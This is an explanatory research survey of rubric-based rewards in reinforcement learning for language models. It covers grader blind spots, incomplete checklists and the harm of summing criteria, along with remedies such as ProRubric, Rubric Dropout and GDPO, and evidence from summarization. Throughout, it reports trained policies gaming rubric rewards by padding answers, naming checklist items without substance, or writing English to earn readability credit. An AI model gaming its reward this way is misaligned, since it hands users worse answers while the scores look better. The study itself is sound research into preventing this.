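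### What a good grader can't see

Even a perfect grader can only apply the checklist it has. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong grader against the base model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the checklist, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

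The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That seems sensible for medical advice, but it favors the base model's shorter answers, and judges with different instructions might have preferred those answers by a smaller margin. The instructions less easily explain the fall in factual correctness, because that scale is based on the number of incorrect claims. A 5 means one or two,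 and a 3 means three or four.

The team's proposed explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something (a fact, a list, a disclaimer, a style of presentation) had 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule, had 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might go wrong.

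During training, the pass rate on inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the pass rate on avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by their weights, the gain added about 13.4 points to the total, and the loss subtracted less than 0.2.

The pass rate on avoidance criteria that ask for correctness in general fits less well, because it rose from 36.2% to 39.1% while the judges without a rubric saw factual correctness get worse. The pass rate on avoidance criteria that forbid something specific fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. The general criteria have only 3.6% of the weight, so perhaps few of the prompts with new errors had one. Or graders may apply them badly, in which case writing more of them would not help much.

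### Why this evidence is correlational

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. For a given prompt, versions of the model that met more inclusion criteria also tended to write longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01). This suggests the answers had more errors mainly because they had more claims.

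Mahmoud and colleagues call these results correlational because they never changed the rubrics. An experiment could retrain the model with more weight on avoidance criteria, or with new ones added. Without that, something else that changed during training could have caused both the better coverage and the extra errors. The grader clearly matters too. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one more than halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science.

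The team repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria make up 22.5% of the weight, and found the same pattern in a milder form. They consider the milder result consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why judges who saw no rubric found a smaller loss of overall quality there (0.24 points instead of 1.02). That balance might explain why judgments made with and without a rubric conflicted less often.

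Graders might also give longer answers higher scores simply because they are longer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested this with six graders. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher. But when one writing model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, the average scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. Graders with a rubric seem to reward answers for the criteria they cover, with length helping only when it lets an answer cover more of them.

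Some evaluations now add the missing criterion for padding by formula. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, uses this adjustment for the harder part of HealthBench:

adjusted score = raw score − 0.0000784 × (length in characters − 2,000)

KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, so the adjustment lowers its score by roughly 16 points out of 100, to 25.3. GPT-5.6-sol's answers average about 1,700 characters, and its score rises by 2 points to 41.2. Undoing the adjustment puts KMed-31B ahead by about 42 to 39, so a single missing criterion can decide which of two models looks better.

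### Making the checklist harder to exploit

Another weakness of a fixed checklist is that once the policy finds an easy trick for satisfying a criterion, that trick earns reward at every later step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random part of each rubric. At every training step, it drops about 30% or 50% of the criteria for a prompt, always keeps at least three, and computes the weighted average from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to the prompt with the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

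On average, dropping criteria at random changes only the scale of an answer's lead over its group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that. What remains is noise, which is largest when the lead depends on a single criterion. If each criterion has the same chance f of being dropped, the variance of the lead is

variance = f × (1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

An answer that leads by 4 points on one criterion has four times the variance (16 against 4) of one that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Broad improvement thus gives the policy a steadier signal than exploiting a single criterion does. The team offers this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

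They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Dropout reduced the later damage:

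| Largest model, average over steps 400–600 | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: stronger grader's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine: criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science: stronger grader's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science: criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited | 37.3% | 29.5% |

In science, the largest gains from dropout were on demanding criteria. At step 600, the pass rate on criteria that required a comparison was 55.9% with dropout and 41.9% without. On criteria that required an example, it was 63.4% with dropout and 59.5% without. The science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

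Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 23.2% with the stronger grader without dropout and 26.2% with 50% dropout. In one of the few repeats, a second run with 50% dropout scored 23.1%, no better than the run without it. The 2-point gain for the larger medical model could easily be luck as well. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it needs repeating too.

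A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six of the team's main comparisons. But the comparison with the largest gain used the second medical run just mentioned. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

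Dropout also can't penalize an error that no criterion covers. That requires changing the list, which *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that still passes every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. Most of this gain disappeared when the first model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer (71.7%).

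The team then trained three small models on rubrics from this method and from four others, always with equal weights. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For the smallest model, they gave a win rate of 24.3% on a test that corrects for length, compared with 18.2% for rubrics that a model had written in one attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try this kind of intervention. The results show that a better rubric can improve a model even when the rewards are still simple sums. But the tests measured overall quality, so they can't show whether any particular error became less common.

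A list written in advance can also go out of date as the policy finds new exploits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, updating the objective over time can avoid the losses that a fixed, incomplete one causes. DR Tulu, a research agent described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), similarly adds negative rules during training whenever a new exploit appears. Other researchers try to recover missing dimensions from a model of people's preferences.

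Even a complete checklist may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model but gives the AI system an objective that includes every attribute people care about. It finds conditions under which optimizing that objective can still be catastrophic, because the objective can still value those attributes in the wrong way. Critics of weighted sums make a related point about rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria are combined shifts the point at which quality collapses.

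## The view that adding up criteria is at fault

Even if a checklist is complete and the grader judges every criterion correctly, the verdicts still have to be combined into one reward, and some researchers think this step causes much of the problem. They offer two explanations. The first is compensation, in which points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, so a model can fail the most important criterion and still score well. The second is crowding out, in which the qualities with the most criteria, the heaviest weights or the most variable scores supply nearly all of the training signal, so training does little to improve the rest.

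### Why a sum favors cheap criteria

Imagine a rubric that gives one point for telling a patient to go to the emergency room when the case calls for it, and one point for a reminder to drink fluids. Write p for the probability that the policy's answer meets a criterion, and w for that criterion's share of the total weight. With a weighted sum,

expected reward = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Raising any p by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 × w to the reward, no matter how hard that is to do or what else the answer gets wrong. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while nearly any model can add a sentence about fluids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that training a policy to maximize this reward does not favor the harder criterion.

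This explains why a policy might never get better at handling emergencies, but not why it would get worse. It would get worse only if the easy additions also did harm, for example by making the emergency advice hard to find among paragraphs of other material.

Before any training, the team checked the incentive by editing the base model's answers, in the same test that showed no penalty for needless medical tests. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the answer's key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changes it. Making both edits should therefore raise the reward by about 6 points.

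### Higher coverage, worse answers

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with a plain weighted sum as the reward. They measured what they call rubric coverage, the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation, which is the number that published work usually reports. They also measured appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physician-written HealthBench criteria that training never used. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, including whether an emergency referral is clear.

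Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from the base model's 54.1 to 26.0. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and appropriateness fell in all three. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

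One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this grading, so the measure of appropriateness depends on how well it judges. Its agreement with the physician verdicts in HealthBench was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about how complex an answer should be (0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians), which is a weakness because the study is about overlong answers.

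### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The team's alternative, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If W is a group's share of the total weight,

reward = W₁ × (1 if all of group 1 holds, otherwise 0) + W₂ × (1 if all of group 2 holds, otherwise 0) + …

Suppose group 1 has four criteria, and an answer meets each one independently of the others. The group then holds with probability p₁p₂p₃p₄, and the incentive to improve on the first criterion is

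gain in expected reward per unit of p₁ = W₁ × p₂p₃p₄

If the group of four criteria has 40% of the weight, each criterion would have 10% in a plain sum, and meeting one would always add 0.10. When the criteria are scored as a group, meeting one adds an expected 0.40 × 0.5³ = 0.05 if the answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of the other three, and 0.40 × 0.9³ = 0.29 if it has a 90% chance. Meeting a criterion is therefore worth more when the answer is likely to meet the rest of the group.

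ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The group with weight 59 covers recognizing an emergency, and its failure clause applies if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

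ProRubric reduces how much passing some criteria can make up for failing others, but doesn't eliminate it, because the groups are still added together. An answer that calls the accident non-urgent but passes the other three groups gets 174 points out of 233, or 75%.

The editing test shows what grouping changes. The middle column below groups the original criteria word for word, without rewriting or failure clauses.

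| Edit to the base model's answer | Plain sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, and the failure clauses penalize a needless test. But deleting the key advice still loses little reward under every version, which is a weakness in a method meant to protect the key decision. A possible reason, based on the incentive formula, is that a group earns nothing if the base model's answer already fails another criterion in it, so deleting the advice loses nothing.

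### What the controls rule out

Several things besides adding up criteria could have caused the fall in appropriateness, so the team trained further models to test them. The figures below are averages of three runs, except those for the untrained base model.

| Reward used in training (Qwen3-4B) | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
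| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Plain sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. ProRubric's answers are much longer than these and score almost 10 points higher, so length alone can't explain the difference between the rewards. It may explain part of the gap with the base model, because even the shortened answers are more than twice as long as the base model's.

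Appropriateness didn't improve when the team tripled the weights of the critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. A defender of totals would say the developer should have given the critical criteria more weight. The team tried only one set of weights, but the result makes this obvious repair look less promising.

A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy's word choices drift from the base model's. A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but also prevented most of the gain in coverage. With a milder penalty, the plain sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. ProRubric with the milder penalty keeps much more of the base model's appropriateness than ProRubric alone, and still improves coverage.

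The team also trained a model to imitate answers supplied with the same prompts, each chosen from six for its rubric score. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. So the prompts weren't the problem, and choosing answers by rubric score isn't always harmful. But imitation lowered other scores, including a drop of 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

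**The grader.** This control is limited because it covered only the grading of finished answers. GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, regraded them and ranked the models in nearly the same order. But every model had trained with the same grader, Doubao-mini, so the study never tested whether a better training grader would have prevented the fall. Some evidence suggests it might have helped. Of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the base model as failing, a close relative of Doubao-mini marked 27.5% as passed. After training on the sum, that figure was about 45%.

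Changing how the criteria are combined did help. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. Asking the grader for one overall score on the whole list recovered 10.7, or 38%, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. ProRubric did about as well on appropriateness when it gave partial credit for a group (36.3), so strict all-or-nothing scoring is not essential. It also did about as well when it put the whole checklist into a single group (36.9). In all the versions that helped, no criterion earns points by itself.

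That also makes the cause harder to identify. In these runs the grader, not a formula, applies the rule that all the criteria in a group must hold, because the rule is part of the text it reads. So grouping changes the grader's task as well as the arithmetic. It may make the task harder, since giving partial credit for compound criteria was the most common mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their graders.

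ProRubric is still 17 points below the base model on appropriateness, probably partly because added material still earns reward in any group it helps complete. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared medical answers without seeing a rubric, it chose the base model over ProRubric in 33% of the pairs where its choice was stable. GPT-5.6-luna chose the base model in 80%.

### Where adding does less harm

The same kind of sum had different effects in other fields. On a common set of four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

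According to the team, the result depends on what a rubric rewards. Medical criteria can often be met with just a mention, so naming an item raises the reward. Science criteria require things like a worked derivation, and 195 of 300 edits that named an item left the reward unchanged. In every field, however, the reward rose when an edit added correct material that nobody had requested. This accounts for the loss in science but not for the gain in writing, where unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points. The team doesn't explain the gain, but it does at least show that adding up criteria doesn't always make answers worse.

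In science, it isn't clear that the answers got worse. Without a rubric, two graders compared the base model's answers with the trained model's in 300 pairs. Among the pairs where each grader had a stable preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90.3% of the time.

The disagreement seems to be about priorities. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the qualities one at a time, it rated at most 1% of the trained model's answers as avoiding redundancy, compared with 35–42% of the base model's. It still preferred the trained answers, apparently because they were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna judged that the completeness didn't justify the length. Neither grader is obviously wrong, and defenders of totals raise this same question of how much of one quality to give up for another.

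Changing the aggregation also helped less in science. Grouping the criteria without rewording them and giving one overall score each recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting the criteria one by one did no better. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5 points.

### How one quality crowds out another

When scores are summed, a policy can offset a low score on one criterion with a high score on another, which is called compensation. Crowding out is a separate problem in which some criteria account for most of the change in the sum, and it can happen even when all the criteria have equal weights.

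In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) used two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, to train small models to translate English into Japanese. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The total rose from 1.32 to 1.50, which hid the drop in accuracy. In one example, the model wrote a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99.

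The team traces this to how much the scores vary. If two rewards are uncorrelated and the group of answers is large, the correlation between one of them and the GRPO advantage is

correlation = standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26. Their correlations with the total are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the more variable reward. Ichihara and colleagues instead divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding. The Llama model trained this way scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A separate grader preferred its translations to the base model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained on the plain sum.

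Liu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method from a different problem. Take two yes-or-no rewards and a group of two answers. In one group, the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second answer earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The GRPO advantages are as follows:

- Totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71.
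- Totals of 0 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71.

An answer that succeeds at everything gets no more reinforcement than one that succeeds at half. GDPO, their method, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. When only one reward differs, the result is still −0.71 and +0.71, because the other reward contributes zero. When both differ, it is −1.41 and +1.41. (A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which preserves this difference.)

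One experiment compared GRPO with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On questions from AIME, a difficult competition, the base model DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was right 29.8% of the time and went over the limit in 91.5% of answers. GRPO cut the overruns to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%. With another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy fell by 6.8 points even under GDPO, so separate normalization doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy.

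Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO also treats answers with the same total identically when the scores can take any value. Image captioning, their field, provides good examples. Captions from an earlier system, CapRL-3B, were 12.6 points better for answering questions about an image, but they were three times as long as the base model's and lost 16.6 points in head-to-head comparisons of quality. Ye and colleagues improved both measures by separately normalizing the rewards for correctness, coverage and language. They also changed the length rule, so separate normalization explains only part of the improvement.

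### When a whole dimension stops improving

Rubrics add another source of crowding out, because some qualities have more criteria than others. For chat prompts, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, by Xia and colleagues, uses five broad categories, which it calls dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The dimensions whose scores rose during training had much more of the weight than those whose scores stalled or fell.

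It is easy to overstate what fell. The flat raw score for communication style turned into a decline only after the team removed its overlap with other dimensions, using a method called Cholesky whitening. This predicts each dimension's score from the dimensions earlier in a fixed order, and keeps the difference:

whitened score = (actual score − score predicted from the earlier dimensions) / standard deviation of that difference

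Suppose communication style normally rises by 1 point when instruction following rises by 2. If instruction following rises by 2 and style doesn't change, the whitened style score falls even though the answers are no worse in style. The falling whitened scores for communication style and factual reliability therefore show that these qualities were lower than the other scores would predict, not that mistakes became more common. Only the conciseness scores fell without any statistical adjustment.

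The team's remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), applies the idea behind GDPO to rubric dimensions. For each prompt, it works in three steps:

1. Compute each answer's score on every dimension that the prompt's rubric covers.
2. Subtract the group's mean for that dimension and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Average the results with equal weights, and normalize the average across the group again.

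They trained Qwen3-4B with each kind of reward and averaged its scores over steps 400 to 600, when quality tends to decline. The table includes the better of two versions of Rubric Dropout, which ignores randomly chosen criteria at each step.

| Test | Base model | Plain sum | Rubric Dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
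| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

FRDA helped least in medicine, where the dimensions had the most even weights to begin with, which fits the explanation. In chat, it also kept conciseness scores higher and answers shorter than the plain sum did (an average length of 4,496 at step 600, compared with 5,180), while the total reward rose just as fast. A developer therefore couldn't have told from the total which model was better.

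The 9-point gain on GPQA Diamond calls for some caution because the test has only 198 questions. ProRubric compared two rewards on this test in three pairs of training runs, and the differences were −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points.

FRDA can't account for a quality that the rubric omits. To cover such qualities, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC) adds a preference model, which gives each answer a single score for how much people would like it. Much of that score repeats what the rubric already measures, so RSDC puts it last in the whitening order and keeps only the part that the rubric dimensions can't predict. RSDC reached 79.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.1 for adding the preference score without whitening.

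But the preference model alone scored 77.1, almost 10 points above the plain rubric sum and well above FRDA. In this experiment, changing the source of judgment helped more than combining the rubric scores in a better way. However, Arena-Hard compares answers by overall preference, so it favors a reward of that kind.

### Why equal influence can backfire

The natural response to crowding out is to give every dimension the same influence, but equal weights alone may not achieve this. When Xia and colleagues averaged the raw dimension scores with equal weights, without normalizing them first, the model scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard, worse than with the original sum. They attribute this to dimensions with widely spread scores dominating instead.

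Even giving every criterion exactly equal influence may not help. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measures a criterion's influence by how much higher the grader scores answers that meet it than answers that don't. This gap varies a lot between criteria. When the researchers used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small gap often means that the grader can barely tell good answers from bad ones on that criterion, and rescaling the scores to widen the gap also makes the grader's errors larger.

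Dividing by a standard deviation carries the same risk. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally faithful, the small differences between their scores are mostly noise, and the division makes that noise as large as a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when a preference model supplied the reward. Liu and colleagues found the opposite when the reward came from fixed rules that check whether a model calls software tools correctly. Without the division, GRPO never learned the required format, and 0% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76% when the division was kept.

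Rewards that penalize rare errors can also have little effect on training. A reward that is the same for every answer in a group has no effect on the update for that prompt, with or without normalization. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealized GDPO normalization, a reward's strength across a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. Suppose answers differ in coverage on 90% of prompts but differ in whether they invent a dose on only 5%. The coverage reward is then 18 times as strong, even though the two rewards have equal weights. The paper's remedy is to take this share into account when weighting each reward.

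### Telling the causes apart

If graders are at fault, adding up the criteria should be safe with a good enough grader. If checklists are at fault, adding should be safe once someone writes the missing criteria. If addition is at fault, the loss should remain after both fixes and shrink when developers combine the criteria differently.

One failure can have all of these causes. A formula that gives an English sentence 0.99 for readability in Japanese is a bad grader, but there was also no criterion requiring the translation to be in Japanese, and the sum let the readability score outweigh the loss of accuracy. Fixing any one of these three problems might have prevented the failure.

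ProRubric compares two of the repairs in one experiment. It adds a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the resulting appropriateness scores.

| | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

Adding the new criterion while still summing the scores gained 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the old criteria without rewording them. Changing to ProRubric gained 10.8 points without the new criterion and 8.9 with it. Each repair helps and neither replaces the other, but even with both, the model remains 11 points below the base model. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adding the new criterion, because that criterion rewards nearly the same thing that the physicians' criteria measure.

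Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, separate wording from arithmetic more cleanly. They study criteria that make sense only if another one holds, such as credit for using evidence when the facts themselves are wrong. Their method, GEAR, leaves the grader's verdicts alone and discounts the dependent criterion by formula:

adjusted score = original score × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

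Here q is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit kept if it doesn't hold. If an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, but its facts have a 0.1 chance of being right and λ is 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25.

Models trained on the plain sum averaged 66.5 across tests of medicine, writing and law. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria but still adding up the scores gave 70.2. Applying the formula to the original criteria gave 73.3. Rewording the criteria achieved a little over half of that improvement, and the rest required a change in the calculation. These are overall scores, however, so they can't show whether factual errors became less common.

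The best comparison of the effects of graders and aggregation comes from *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. On its harder ranking test, replacing a weak grader with a stronger one raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 14.9% to 37.0%. Better aggregation, which limited the influence of extreme scores, raised the share to 16.1% with the weak grader and 42.1% with the strong one. The grader mattered much more than the aggregation, which helped more when the grader was strong. But this test defines the best answer as the one that meets the most criteria. Under that definition, it is acceptable for an answer to make up for failing some criteria by meeting others, so the test can't reveal any harm from this.

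An experiment could settle this by training the same base model with every combination of a weak or strong grader, a short or full checklist, and a sum or a product within each group. A program would compute the sum and the product from the same separate verdicts, so the grader's task would stay the same. Further runs could normalize each dimension before adding, to test for crowding out. The researchers would repeat each run several times and have people who had not seen the rubric count particular errors, such as unsupported claims. If the errors still increased under the sum with the strong grader and the full checklist, but not under the product, compensation would be the cause. If they stopped increasing under the sum as well, better graders and checklists would be enough.

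## Evidence from summarization

The competing views disagree first about whether total scores hide real losses in practice. Summarization is a good field for checking this because anyone can compare a summary with its source, sentence by sentence. Summarization researchers also ran into the problem early.

### From word overlap to separate counts

For many years researchers scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate reference summaries of news articles, then used reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. This raised its score from 35.5 to 39.1 on one version of the measure. But on a scale of 1 to 10, people who rated summaries of 100 articles gave the new ones 4.18 for readability,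 down from 6.76, and 6.32 for relevance, down from 7.14. One new summary of an article about Formula One contained fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but still had a higher ROUGE score than the earlier model's summary of the same article.

The damage was obvious in the output, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the model's scores out of its comparison because the summaries were hard to read.

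ROUGE doesn't measure readability, so the reward didn't count this error. Paulus and colleagues fixed it by training on the ROUGE reward and the original imitation objective together. The resulting model scored 7.04 for readability, 7.45 for relevance and 36.9 on ROUGE. But its summary of the racing article still says that the driver Jenson Button was someone's team mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain", although the article says Button never started the race there. Neither rating scale counted factual errors separately.

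Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, added rewards for including important content and for entailment (whether one text follows logically from another). Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to an earlier model's for relevance and readability.

More recent work often measures three qualities separately:

- faithfulness = sentences without a factual error / all sentences in the summary
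- coverage = key facts that the summary includes / all key facts
- conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact / all sentences in the summary

A key fact is a short statement of one piece of information. In automatic evaluation, a language model usually extracts the key facts from a reference summary, then checks them against the summary under test. The total is the plain average of the three scores.

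In one example, models summarized a radio report about US-Pakistan relations. GPT-4-turbo's summary scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for coverage and 100% for conciseness, an average of 87%. A smaller model's summary also covered 60% of the key facts, but it mentioned an attack on the US embassy in Islamabad that isn't in the report. It scored 25% for faithfulness and 50% for conciseness, an average of 45%.

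Faithfulness is the share of sentences without errors, so it can stay the same when the number of errors rises. A summary with one false sentence out of four scores 75%, and so does one with two out of eight. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied showed this pattern.

### What happened when the total came from a weak grader

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested how different kinds of total affect the three scores. They had 13 models summarize 14,000 documents from seven sources, including news, medical papers and meetings. Llama 3 models then graded the summaries in four ways. The resulting dataset, FeedSum, has about 125,000 graded summaries for each way.

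They used these grades to train Llama3-8b-instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two summaries of the same document and makes the model more likely to produce the better one and less likely to produce the worse one. They treated the summary with the higher total as the better one, and trained each version of the model on 92,000 pairs.

In the table, the first number in each cell comes from human annotators and the number in brackets from automatic evaluation.

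| Grades used in training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.902 (0.864) | 0.636 (0.583) | 0.784 (0.450) | 0.774 (0.632) |
| One overall rating, weak grader | 0.868 (0.836) | 0.669 (0.594) | 0.826 (0.453) | 0.787 (0.628) |
| One overall rating, strong grader | 0.947 (0.878) | 0.675 (0.595) | 0.840 (0.514) | 0.820 (0.662) |
| Average of three ratings, strong grader | 0.925 (0.889) | 0.664 (0.581) | 0.869 (0.516) | 0.819 (0.662) |
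| Average of counted scores, strong grader | 0.980 (0.931) | 0.697 (0.614) | 0.959 (0.659) | 0.879 (0.735) |

With the weak grader, the human annotators found that a rise in the average score from 0.774 to 0.787 hid a fall in faithfulness from 0.902 to 0.868. The share of sentences with a factual error therefore rose from 9.8% to 13.2%.

This result alone is weak evidence because the annotators read only 70 summaries from each model. If each summary had about four sentences, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, so a fall of 3.4 points could be due to chance. But the automatic evaluation, which used 1,400 documents, showed a similar fall. When GPT-4o, a model from another company, graded the same comparison, the score fell from 0.864 to 0.843. When the team repeated the training with the smaller model Gemma-2b, faithfulness fell from 0.558 to 0.507.

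The loss of faithfulness therefore looks real. It is less clear that the total hid it, because the average fell slightly in both automatic evaluations of the Llama model. For Gemma-2b, the average stayed level, at 0.447 before and 0.448 after.

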